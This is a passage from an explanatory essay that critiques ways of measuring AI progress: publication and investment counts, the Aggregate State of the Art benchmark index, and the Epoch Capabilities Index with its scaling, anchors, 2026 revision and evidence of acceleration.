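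One likely reason is that much of the work behind those systems is never published as a paper. Companies made over 90% of notable models in 2025. The most capable models are also the least transparent, and their developers increasingly withhold the training code, the size of the dataset and the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Counting papers might have captured most of the important work in the early 2010s, but today it misses a good deal of the work at the frontier, and nobody outside the companies can say how much.

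The count may also overstate how much research is being done. Language models have made text easier to produce, and researchers use them routinely. The AI Index team used ChatGPT and Claude to refine and copy-edit its drafts. Such help may allow researchers writing in a second language to publish sound work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. But if each paper takes less effort to write, the number of papers can rise without any increase in research.

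The publication count omits some company research, and it is inflated because papers have become easier to write. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, and both have probably grown since 2022. Annual totals could look steady even if what a publication represents has changed considerably.

Citations help a little, since they give influential papers more weight than ignored ones. The Vibrancy Tool weights citations slightly more than the number of papers. But citations take years to accumulate, so they are less useful to a forecaster who wants to know what happened recently, and unpublished work gets none.

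### People

Course enrolment, the third part of the 2017 index, measures students' interest well before they do any research. Later data series cover people closer to the workforce. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the extra graduates went into academia rather than industry, which produces nearly all notable models.

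The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year. An index that gave migration a large weight would show American AI in steep decline, even though the AI Index also reports that an American company had the best model in March 2026.

Headcounts will also become a less reliable measure of activity as AI improves, because AI can do part of the work of building AI. The number of people employed could fall while output rises. Software development may already show this. AI's measured productivity gains are clearest there, and the number of American developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, although the number of older developers is still growing. AI may not have caused the fall, but if it did, a forecaster who used the number of young programmers as an indicator of activity would mistake the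 effect of more capable AI for a slowdown.

### Does activity run ahead of performance?

The best argument for including activity data is that effort comes before results. Companies must raise money before they can build a data centre, and build it before they can train a model there. If funding collapsed tomorrow, benchmark scores would not yet reflect it, but a forecaster would have reason to expect slower progress in a year or two.

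Activity series, such as investment and publication counts, also last longer than benchmarks. They don't saturate, and they cover years before today's benchmarks existed. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, AI systems went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year, and a series that lasts one year is of little use for a long projection.

The evidence that activity predicts performance is weaker than the reasoning for expecting it to. The small dip in venture capital in the 2017 report came shortly before several years of rapid improvement in language models, though a single dip in one series is only weak evidence against the link.

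Comparing the United States with China is a better test of whether activity reliably predicts later performance. The American lead in the published vibrancy scores grew from 30 points in 2023 to 42 in 2024, and American private investment in 2025 was 23 times China's. Stanford HAI nonetheless considers the gap in model performance effectively closed. China's DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, the two countries have traded the lead several times since, and by March 2026 the top American model was ahead by 2.7%.

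Supporters of activity data have decent replies. The list of indicators changed between the two vibrancy scores, so part of the widening may be artificial. The investment figures leave out much Chinese state money. Following also costs less than leading, because a follower can learn from what the leader has shown to be possible. This last reply is the strongest. If it is right, total investment could still drive progress at the frontier, even though national shares of investment are a poor guide to which countries are there. But it also means that a dollar buys very different amounts of progress depending on who spends it and when, and a forecaster can't work out that rate from the investment series.

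### The missing threshold

Paper counts and dollar amounts have no human level to be compared with, so no value of either series marks the arrival of general AI. Hanson's percentages did have a human level, though a vague one.

The size of the economy limits investment. If American private investment kept growing at its 2023–2025 rate, it would exceed the country's entire annual output, about $30 trillion, in 2032. The trend has to break before then, but we can't infer from this whether general AI will come before the break, after it or not at all. Revenue is somewhat more closely linked to capability, since customers pay for work that AI does, and the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, uses it as one basis for its dates.

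To get a date from papers or dollars, a forecaster first has to estimate how much performance a given amount of effort produces. The Aggregate State of the Art index uses them in roughly this way. The forecaster then has to take the threshold from the performance data.

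## The Aggregate State of the Art index: thousands of benchmarks in one series

In January 2025, Douglas and Verstyuk published a study of how much AI progress a given amount of effort produces. They compared several measures of output (papers, patents and benchmark scores) with two inputs, computing capital and labour. No single benchmark covers much of AI, so they also built a broad performance measure, the Aggregate State of the Art in ML (machine learning) index. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best result reported so far.

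The index draws on 8,858 benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public database where researchers and volunteers submitted results from published papers. Each benchmark pairs a task with a dataset, such as image classification with ImageNet.

### From one record to the index

Averaging the scores themselves would be hopeless, because they come in too many units. Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks*, catalogued 1,995 performance metrics. Douglas and Verstyuk average rates of improvement instead, one day at a time:

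1. For each new record, calculate the improvement on the old one. If higher is better, this is new / old − 1. If lower is better, as with an error rate, it is 1 − new / old.
2. Average the day's improvements, weighting each benchmark by the number of results recorded on it so far.
3. Multiply the average by the number of records set that day, and divide by the number of benchmarks that joined the database in the past year.
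4. Add 1, and multiply the previous day's index by the result.
5. Take the logarithm of the whole series and set it to 1 in 2009, when the database reached 50 benchmarks.

Suppose researchers set two records every day. One raises accuracy from 80% to 82% on a benchmark with 200 recorded results, a relative improvement of 2.5%. The other raises accuracy from 40% to 50% on a benchmark with 50 results, a relative improvement of 25%. The average improvement, weighted by number of results, is (200 × 2.5% + 50 × 25%) / 250 = 7%. If 200 benchmarks joined the index in the past year, the index grows by 7% × 2 / 200 = 0.07% per day. That compounds to 29% over a year, so the index (before taking the logarithm) doubles about every 2.7 years.

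Without the third step the index would grow by 7% a day, or about 50-billion-fold in a year. So some such step is needed, but its exact form matters enormously. Douglas and Verstyuk calculated six versions of the index. Two leave out the third step. The other four either weight benchmarks equally or by recorded results, and divide by either every benchmark so far (an "expanding" index) or only those added in the past year (a "renewing" index). If the database in the example holds 2,000 benchmarks, of which 200 are new, the same records give these doubling times:

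| Weighting | Expanding: divide by all 2,000 | Renewing: divide by the 200 new ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 13.8 years | 1.4 years |
| By recorded results | 27 years | 2.7 years |

The systems and their scores are identical in all four cells. Douglas and Verstyuk prefer the version in the bottom right, which they call the Aggregate State of the Art index. They have a decent reason for using the renewing form, because obsolete benchmarks would otherwise hold down the index's growth forever. But the index's doubling time is less objective than that of the number of transistors on a chip, which anyone can count.

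The renewing correction also makes the index grow faster when researchers create fewer benchmarks. Old benchmarks drop out of the denominator after a year, but new records on them still count in the numerator. If researchers kept breaking records at the same pace but created half as many new benchmarks, the index would grow about twice as fast. Such a slowdown is plausible. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) analysed 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from the same database and found that researchers set up fewer new language benchmarks in 2020 than in the years before.

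Because the index uses rates of improvement, replacing a saturated test with a harder one can't lower it, though the same change would lower an average score. The new test slows the index's growth in its first year, because it counts in the denominator, and adds to the index whenever someone improves on its first result. Statisticians link price indices in a similar way when products disappear from shops.

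Pooling thousands of benchmarks also smooths out sudden jumps. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 performance curves by shape. Of these, 460 rose fairly continuously, 378 flattened early, and 241 stayed flat and then rose suddenly. A forecaster following one of those 241 would have seen no progress until the jump. Pooling smooths less well when many benchmarks jump at once, as language benchmarks seem to have done around 2018 and 2019.

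### Accuracy up or error down

The first step of the calculation gives very different results for the same advance depending on whether the database recorded successes or failures. Pooling more benchmarks does not remove this flaw.

| What the database records | Before | After | Improvement counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 98% | 99% | 1.0% |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| Accuracy on a very hard test | 1% | 2% | 100% |

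The first two rows describe the same system answering the same questions, but the second counts for about fifty times as much in the index. The third row, also a gain of one correct answer in every hundred, counts for nearly a hundred times as much as the first. A field can therefore contribute more to the index because its researchers report error rates or prefer tests that no system can pass yet.

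The index also depends on how researchers space out their publications. If an error rate falls from 4% to 2% and later to 1%, the index counts two improvements of 50%, for a total of 100%. If one paper cuts the rate from 4% to 1%, the index counts only 75%. The effect is reversed for accuracy, where two doublings count as 200% in total and a single fourfold rise counts as 300%.

Ott and colleagues avoid the unit problem by dividing each gain by the benchmark's total gain from its first result to its latest. If accuracy on a benchmark has risen from 90% to 99%, the step from 98% to 99% is one ninth of the total, or 11%. The share is the same if the database records error rates instead of accuracy. With this method, however, every benchmark's gains add up to 100%, so it shows when progress happened but not how much there was.

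Using odds would be another fix. A system with 98% accuracy gives 49 right answers for each wrong one, and at 99% it gives 99, so the odds of a right answer roughly double. The odds of a wrong answer roughly halve, which is a change of the same size on a logarithmic scale. Latent-trait models, which estimate one underlying ability from many tests, commonly score systems on this kind of scale.

### What 8,858 benchmarks amount to

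The number of benchmarks makes the index sound more comprehensive than it is. Only about one in eight (1,106 of 8,858) has ten or more results. Ott and colleagues found that just 51% of their benchmarks had results from at least three different dates. A benchmark with one result cannot show improvement, so it only slows the index down in its first year.

Weighting by recorded results concentrates influence further. In Papers With Code, the most popular 10% of language datasets appear in as many papers as the other 90%, and the top 5% of vision datasets appear in as many as the other 95%. Vision also has nearly twice as many benchmarks as language in Ott and colleagues' data (2,447 against 1,318). These shares reflect what researchers found interesting or convenient to measure. A long list of image-labelling tests does little to help a forecaster of general AI judge whether any important ability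 is missing.

Even the number of results depends on what the person filling in the table decides to copy. In *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) went back to 43 papers from which an earlier dataset had taken 295 best results, and found 3,568 when they recorded every result, including baselines and failed variants. A state-of-the-art index mostly needs the best results. But if some volunteers enter only the best result and others enter every row, the second group's benchmarks get more weight just because they have more rows.

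Errors in the database can do lasting damage because the index only tracks record scores. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which describes automatically built rankings for one subfield, warns that results from different evaluation methods can end up in the same table, and that even people find it hard to judge which results are compatible. Suppose a score of 90% from an easier test procedure enters a table where the record under the proper procedure is 60%. The index immediately registers a 50% improvement. Later systems that score 70% or 80% under the proper procedure add nothing to the index, so part of the error is real progress counted too early. If no system ever reaches 90% under that procedure, the rest of the error is permanent.

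### Output from computing power and people

Douglas and Verstyuk relate their output measures to inputs through a production function, a formula economists use to describe how inputs combine into output:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here Y is a year's output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. The exponents mean that 1% more computing power yields about 0.2% more output, and 1% more researchers about 0.8% more. Doubling the computing power alone raises output by 15% (2^0.2 = 1.15), doubling the researchers alone raises it by 74%, and doubling both doubles it.

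The 0.2 comes from the American accounts for scientific research and development services, not from AI data. Wages and other compensation take about 80% of that industry's value added, which leaves about 20% for capital. If markets are competitive, each input earns in proportion to what it contributes, so these income shares can serve as exponents. Because Douglas and Verstyuk took the figure from elsewhere, they couldn't adjust it to make the curves match, and the model could have failed badly. That makes a decent fit more impressive than one with an exponent chosen after the fact.

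The 0.2 figure is rough because the 20% covers buildings, laboratory equipment and everything else that isn't labour. Douglas and Verstyuk accept that it may therefore be an upper bound on the contribution of computing power.

The formula gives a simple explanation for why AI papers and patents double about every ten years in the data, while computing power doubles about every two. In ten years, computing power doubles five times, so it grows 2^5 = 32-fold. Raising 32 to the exponent 0.2 gives 2, so output doubles once. In general, if the number of researchers stays the same, the doubling time of output equals the doubling time of computing power divided by the exponent.

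The assumption about labour matters because labour has the larger exponent. If the number of researchers also grew by 2% a year, output would double in about eight years instead of ten. Douglas and Verstyuk find that American employment in the relevant occupations grew faster than the workforce as a whole, but that this growth slowed considerably after 2000.

They also compare 0.2 with the exponents in scaling laws, which describe how the error of one type of model falls as developers train it with more computing power. Those exponents mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.15, and Douglas and Verstyuk consider the similarity noteworthy. It looks less close when turned into time:

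| Exponent on computing power | Where it comes from | Time for output to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Low end of the scaling laws | 40 years |
| 0.15 | High end of the scaling laws | 13 years |
| 0.2 | Accounts of the research industry | 10 years |
| 0.45 | Capital's share in the whole American economy | 4.4 years |

All of these assume that computing power doubles every two years and labour stays constant. Douglas and Verstyuk caution that the two exponents describe different things, since a scaling law covers one kind of model on one task, while the production function covers the whole field, including the invention of better models. There is therefore little reason to expect the exponents to agree, or to treat a loose agreement as confirmation.

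### Does one function fit every output?

Douglas and Verstyuk argue that the same function, with the same exponent of 0.2, fits their different output measures reasonably well. It does fit papers and patents, but the benchmark measures double every 2.5 to 3 years, three to four times as fast as the five-to-one rule implies. With computing power doubling every two years, the exponent would have to be between 0.67 and 0.8 to produce that growth.

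R², the share of the variation in a series that a model accounts for, is a poor test of whether the model has the growth rate right. The reported values are therefore less reassuring than they look. They are 0.88 for papers and 0.73 for the Aggregate State of the Art index, which has only 14 yearly observations. Most of the variation in a series that rises every year is the rise itself, so a model that also rises can have a high R² even if its growth rate is wrong. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate only one number for each output, the average level of A, which moves the predicted line up or down without changing its slope. If the true series were a perfectly straight line that grew twice as fast as predicted, R² under the usual definition would still be 0.75.

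Their main explanation of the gap is that AI's share of all computing resources probably grew substantially after 2012. Their data cover every computer American businesses bought, whatever its use, so a shift towards AI wouldn't show up. They also suggest that A may grow over time, for example because AI tools make researchers more productive.

The first explanation holds up well against more recent figures. Stanford HAI estimated that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. Dividing that seven months by 0.2 implies that output should double about every 2.9 years, which is well within the range of the benchmark measures. The years don't match those in the study, but the size of the effect is about right.

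Applying it creates two new problems, though. Papers and patents came out of the same field in the same years. If the relevant computing power doubled every seven months, they should also have doubled every three years, but they took ten. Most papers don't need frontier computing, which could explain the difference, but then papers and benchmark records depend on different inputs, and a single function can't cover both.

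The second problem is that Douglas and Verstyuk use data on all American computers and all computer scientists, not only those devoted to AI. They argue that A absorbs the difference as long as AI's share of each stays constant, but their explanation of the gap requires a growing share. They could drop the assumption by measuring AI computing directly, and they name a better estimate of it as an important open question.

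A more basic difficulty is that benchmark indices, unlike counts of papers, have no natural unit. Whether AI performance has doubled depends on conventions, such as which of the four versions of the index above is used. The chess measure also depends on a convention. Douglas and Verstyuk divide chess ratings by 400 and treat the result as a natural logarithm, so output doubles every 277 points. On the rating scale, however, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the odds double every 120 points. Measuring output by the odds would therefore cut the doubling time by more than half for the same ratings.

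The last step of the Aggregate State of the Art calculation, which sets the logarithmic series to 1 in 2009, could also affect the measured growth rate. Adding a constant would leave the growth rate unchanged, but dividing by the 2009 value would not. If that value were 0.5, dividing would double the slope and halve the doubling time. The gap between ten years and 2.5 to 3 years may therefore partly reflect how the benchmark measures were scaled, and the study provides no way to separate this effect from any real difference in the pace of progress.

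The equation still offers a plausible account of why papers and patents grow so much more slowly than computing power. Its use for forecasting depends on people remaining the scarce input. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, more computing power would also mean more labour. Both inputs would then double every two years and, because their exponents add up to 1, output would too, instead of every ten years as the equation gives today. The historical trend does not indicate when this change might happen.

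### After Papers With Code

Douglas and Verstyuk downloaded their data on 23 November 2024 and hoped that others would continue the index. According to *Papers with Code* (2026), a page on Codesota, which presents itself as a successor site, Meta shut down the index's source database in July 2025, and the old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

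López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) recall in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* that the site joined Facebook's AI division in 2019 with a promise to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". They count historical benchmark tables among the losses and consider the information not fully recoverable. However, quite a lot of it survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which includes the evaluation tables. Hugging Face dates the files to the end of July, so they could extend the index by about eight months beyond the original download.

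Going further is harder because, as López-Moreno and colleagues point out, Hugging Face's own rankings require a model to be publicly available on its platform and to work with its evaluation software. Papers With Code accepted results reported anywhere. A database limited to downloadable models would miss much of the frontier, since the strongest models generally come from companies that keep them private.

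A closer replacement appeared in May 2026. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a revival of the site, which Niels had launched a week earlier and which had about 3,000 evaluations. The new site takes in blog posts and code repositories as well as papers, which matters now that developers announce important models without a conventional paper. AI agents read the papers and build the rankings, and Niels was checking the results himself. This takes far less work than the old method, which Timmer and colleagues describe as labour-intensive and in constant need of upkeep, but one person can check only a limited number of tables.

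Joining the new data to the old without distorting the index would require matching each benchmark on the relaunched site with its predecessor in the archive and filling in the ten months when neither site was running. The index needs a previous record before it can count an improvement, but Niels began with papers he already knew to be state of the art, so many benchmarks would enter at today's best score with no history. Worse, the third step divides by the number of benchmarks added in the past year. If every benchmark on the relaunched site counted as new, growth would appear to collapse in the first year, then leap a year later when they all left the denominator together.

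The index can't simply be updated, but it can probably be rebuilt. Whoever rebuilds it might as well fix how it treats accuracy and error too.

### A growth rate with no arrival date

If someone did all this and found that the index still doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, ten years of such growth would make it 10 to 16 times as large. That figure has no obvious connection to general AI, because the index has no maximum and no value that corresponds to human performance.

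The index loses the human level in its first step. Suppose one benchmark's record rises from 40% to 80%, where people score 75%, and another's rises from 10% to 20%, where people score 95%. AI has overtaken people on the first and remains far below them on the second. Both count as a 100% improvement, and the index doesn't distinguish them once they are multiplied into the product. Overtaking people needn't show up in the scores either, since the ratings of chess programs kept rising after a machine beat the world champion.

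A forecaster could still declare that general AI will arrive when the index reaches some multiple of its present value. The number of years is then easy to calculate:

| Threshold | Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 3 years | Doubling every 10 years, like papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times today's value | 8 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| 100 times | 17 years | 20 years | 66 years |
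| 1,000 times | 25 years | 30 years | 100 years |

The data give no reason to prefer one row over another. Better measurement might settle whether the index doubles every 2.5 years or every three, which would move the date by a few years. Choosing a threshold of 1,000 instead of 10 moves it by about two decades at the same growth rate.

Forecasters also couldn't find the right multiple by waiting for AI to reach human level on all the benchmarks in the database and then reading off the index, because researchers keep adding tests that current systems fail. To say how far AI still has to go, forecasters need a scale that measures both AI and human performance.

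## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one ability behind many tests

Exam boards sometimes have to compare students who sat different exams. They can use a latent-trait model, which explains scores on many tests by each test-taker's single unobserved ability and each test's difficulty. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind applied this method to AI, treating models as the students and benchmarks as the exams. Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in.

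The method gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale. In principle, this scale could also include people, unlike the Aggregate State of the Art index.

### From capability to score

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%. For a benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1, the equation gives these scores:

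| Model's capability | Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | −10 | 27% |
| 150 | 0 | 50% |
| 165 | 15 | 82% |

The slope determines how fast scores rise around the midpoint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability near its difficulty, while WeirdML works over a wider range.

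Unlike Stanford's vibrancy index, the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't need weights set by hand. A benchmark has little influence on a model's estimated capability if the model scores close to 0% or 100% on it, because a wide range of capabilities would produce nearly the same score. But the choice of benchmarks still acts as a weighting. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions stayed the same.

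### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark and a new model only a hard one, and each scored 50%. These scores alone don't show how far apart the two models are. Now suppose a third model took both benchmarks and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model is 20 points above the easy benchmark and 10 points below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 30 points more difficult. A model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 30 points ahead of the old one.

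This result depends entirely on the third model. If its developer had trained it specifically for the hard benchmark and it had scored 50% there, the estimated gap would have been only 20 points. Many such links make the estimate less sensitive to one unusual model, which is one reason Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

A few scores that Epoch AI published for an early edition of the index link three math tests of increasing difficulty. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME of competition problems, and FrontierMath of problems up to research level.

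| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 11% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking) | 139.2 | | 58% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | | 87% | 25% |

LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 share no test in the table, but GPT-4 connects them. Its 1% score on the competition problems is a weak link, since a much worse model would also have scored near zero. The index is strong because it combines many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

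### Two models fix the scale

The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the scores unchanged. The data therefore can't determine where zero is on the scale or how large a point is.

Epoch AI fixes the index's scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150, much as the Celsius scale used the freezing and boiling points of water. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. According to Epoch AI, a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

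Ho and colleagues used a different scale, which they fixed with one benchmark instead of two models. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on this scale, so one unit equals about 24 index points.

### The record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

The table shows some of the models that set a record when they came out. The values up to June 2026 come from a series Epoch AI calculated from data dated 1 September. The last two come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, after a change of method.

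| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
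| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | not given |

Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimated this rate by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026. The line reaches 168 on 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record model.

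Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, which is 6 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. That score is almost exactly at the upper edge of the interval. If the old trend still held, about one new record in twenty would land above that edge. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but caution that it is just one data point. The change of method shifted scores by about a point on average, which is enough to move Fable 5.2 across the edge.

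Before the jump, no model released in July or the first half of August beat Claude Fable 5, and by the end of August the line had risen to 165 while the record stood at 162.5. The record rose 11.5 points in the five months from June, a rate of 27 a year, compared with 24 points in the fifteen months from GPT-5, or 19 a year. The faster recent rate could reflect a real acceleration or an uneven release schedule, and a few more releases should be enough to tell which.

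Developers could also raise the record by training specifically for the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating models' capabilities separately on benchmarks that AI companies report and on those they don't. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, or about 3 index points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size, so the test found no clear evidence of gaming. With only 19 benchmarks, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

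### When did progress speed up?

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting a line with one bend to the scores of record-setting models. The line fit best with the bend in April 2024. The record rose by 0.352 units a year (about 8 index points) before that and by 0.689 (about 16) afterward, or 1.95 times as fast.

They also tested the method on artificial data. When progress doubled in speed, the method typically detected the change within two or three months, but when there was no acceleration, it still falsely reported one 38% of the time on average. They had decided to count only a doubling or more as a detection, and the real data fell just short of that, so this result is fairly weak evidence by itself.

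Epoch AI's newer comparison uses data up to September 2026 and sorts models by type instead of searching for a date. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others 6. This gap is weaker evidence for an effect of the reasoning method than it appears, because the 6 depends heavily on a single year. Claude 3 Opus, the first model in that series to beat GPT-4 by any margin, came out almost a year after GPT-4 and scored only 0.3 points higher. Over the next twelve months, the record for models without reasoning rose 11 points, from 126.5 to 137.6.

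So non-reasoning models were already improving at close to the later rate in 2024, which is consistent with a bend in the trend that April, five months before the first reasoning models. The reasoning models' trend line also started nearly 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models. On this reading, reasoning brought a one-off jump and a moderate increase in pace, on top of a recovery from a slow 2023. Whether 2023 was slow is also uncertain, because GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score is near the low end, progress that year was steady.

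A forecaster in June 2024 who extended a line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have projected a rise of 3 points a year and a score of about 133 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Ho and colleagues ran a similar test from September 2024 on their own data, and their projection was also too low, but by much less. The size of the error therefore depends on which early models the line includes.

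### The revision of November 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI calculated the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the benchmark scores, and estimated the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on resampled data. For the revised index, it uses Bayesian statistics, starting from broad assumptions about each unknown value and using the data to work out how probable each possible value is. A model's published score is now the average of the resulting distribution for its capability, and the published interval covers the middle 90% of that distribution.

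The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's results typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, they vary by 6 around 90% and by 2 around 99%. A model that scores 89% where the equation predicts 99% is therefore much more surprising than one that scores 40% where it predicts 50%.

The main benefit is in comparing models. Epoch AI can now say that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities assume that one capability explains the scores and that the curve has the right shape, and they don't include the chance that those assumptions are wrong.

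Old scores also change even when the method doesn't, because each new result leads to a recalculation for all models and benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, in its high setting, scored 144.3 in the early edition and 146.8 in the table for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, although the model was the same. The difference equals about two months of progress.

New benchmarks are a likely cause of such shifts. When a hard benchmark first appears, nearly all models score close to zero, so the data barely constrain its difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate it. Once a few models succeed, the difficulty estimate becomes more precise, and the estimated capabilities of the models that took the test change with it.

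When these changes move either of the two anchors, they also affect other models' scores. Suppose that before rescaling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 0, GPT-5 at 2 and a new model at 4.4. The anchors must be 20 points apart, so each raw unit equals 10 points and the new model gets 174. If later results raise GPT-5 to 2.2 and the other two stay the same, a raw unit equals only 9.1 points and the new model falls to 170. The yearly gain also shrinks by about a tenth, so anyone who had extended a trend from the old values would have to recalculate it.

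Uncertainty grows with distance from the anchors for the same reason. In the September series, the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same as GPT-5, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI may revisit the anchors. Choosing new ones nearer the frontier would help with forecasting but would change every published value.

### Is every point the same size?

According to Epoch AI, the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, a straight line on the index means steady progress. But the equal spacing comes from the S-shaped curve the method assumes, and a different curve would space the models differently.

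Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line fitted the scores about as well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve) and performed similarly at predicting scores left out of the calculation. The table shows what each curve implies for a model that improves on a single benchmark. The S-curve has a slope of 0.1, and the straight line matches its steepness at the midpoint.

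| Improvement in score | Gain with the S-curve | Gain with the cut-off line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% to 73% | 10 points | 9 points |
| 73% to 88% | 10 points | 6 points |
| 88% to 95% | 10 points | 3 points |

The same scores fit both curves about equally well, but the model improves by the same amount each time under the S-curve, while its progress slows to less than a third of its earlier rate under the other.

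In practice the disagreement is smaller than in this example, because the index combines benchmarks of many difficulties. A model near the top of one test is usually in the middle of another, where the two curves nearly agree. All the benchmarks must also share the same type of curve, so arbitrarily stretching one part of the scale would make some predictions worse. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped benchmarks and repeated the calculation 100 times, the yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases.

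METR's time horizons, which Ho and colleagues hadn't used to build the scale, give it some outside support. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the typical single benchmark. So equal steps on the index correspond roughly to equal multiples of task length. Around the launch of the index, 5 points meant about a doubling.

That result makes the index more credible as a measure of something real, but it doesn't show that progress is steady. The index rises 14 points a year and the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, so the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year. The same history is a straight line in index points and an exponential curve in hours, and neither is the natural unit for measuring progress. Epoch AI accepts this and warns that other things people care about may not be linear in index points.

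A sudden change of pace would still show up if the index used different units. Gradually stretching the scale can turn a straight line into one that steepens gradually, but it can't create an abrupt change of pace at one date. The evidence that progress sped up suddenly with the first reasoning models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it became 2.3 times as fast (14 / 6). Extending the line for several years is riskier, because it takes the index far beyond the range in which anyone has checked the size of a point against something else.

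### Is there a single general ability?

Two models can have the same index value and very different strengths. In the early edition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an index value of 146.2 and OpenAI's o4-mini, in its medium setting, had 141.9, yet o4-mini solved 19% of the FrontierMath problems and Gemini solved 10%. The contrast was sharper among small models. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a programming model, had an index value of 84.5 but solved 35% of the GSM8K problems, while Falcon-7B had 95.0 and solved 7%.

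For most benchmarks, though, a single capability predicts scores well. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Similarly, people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor of intelligence. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test.

But the same numbers could arise without any general ability. Among children of all ages, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because older children are taller and know more words. Newer AI models likewise tend to be trained with more computing power and better data, which help with mathematics, programming and reading at once. When a data set runs from LLaMA-7B to GPT-5, this shared growth accounts for much of the variation. A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time,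 just as one would compare ten-year-olds with other ten-year-olds.

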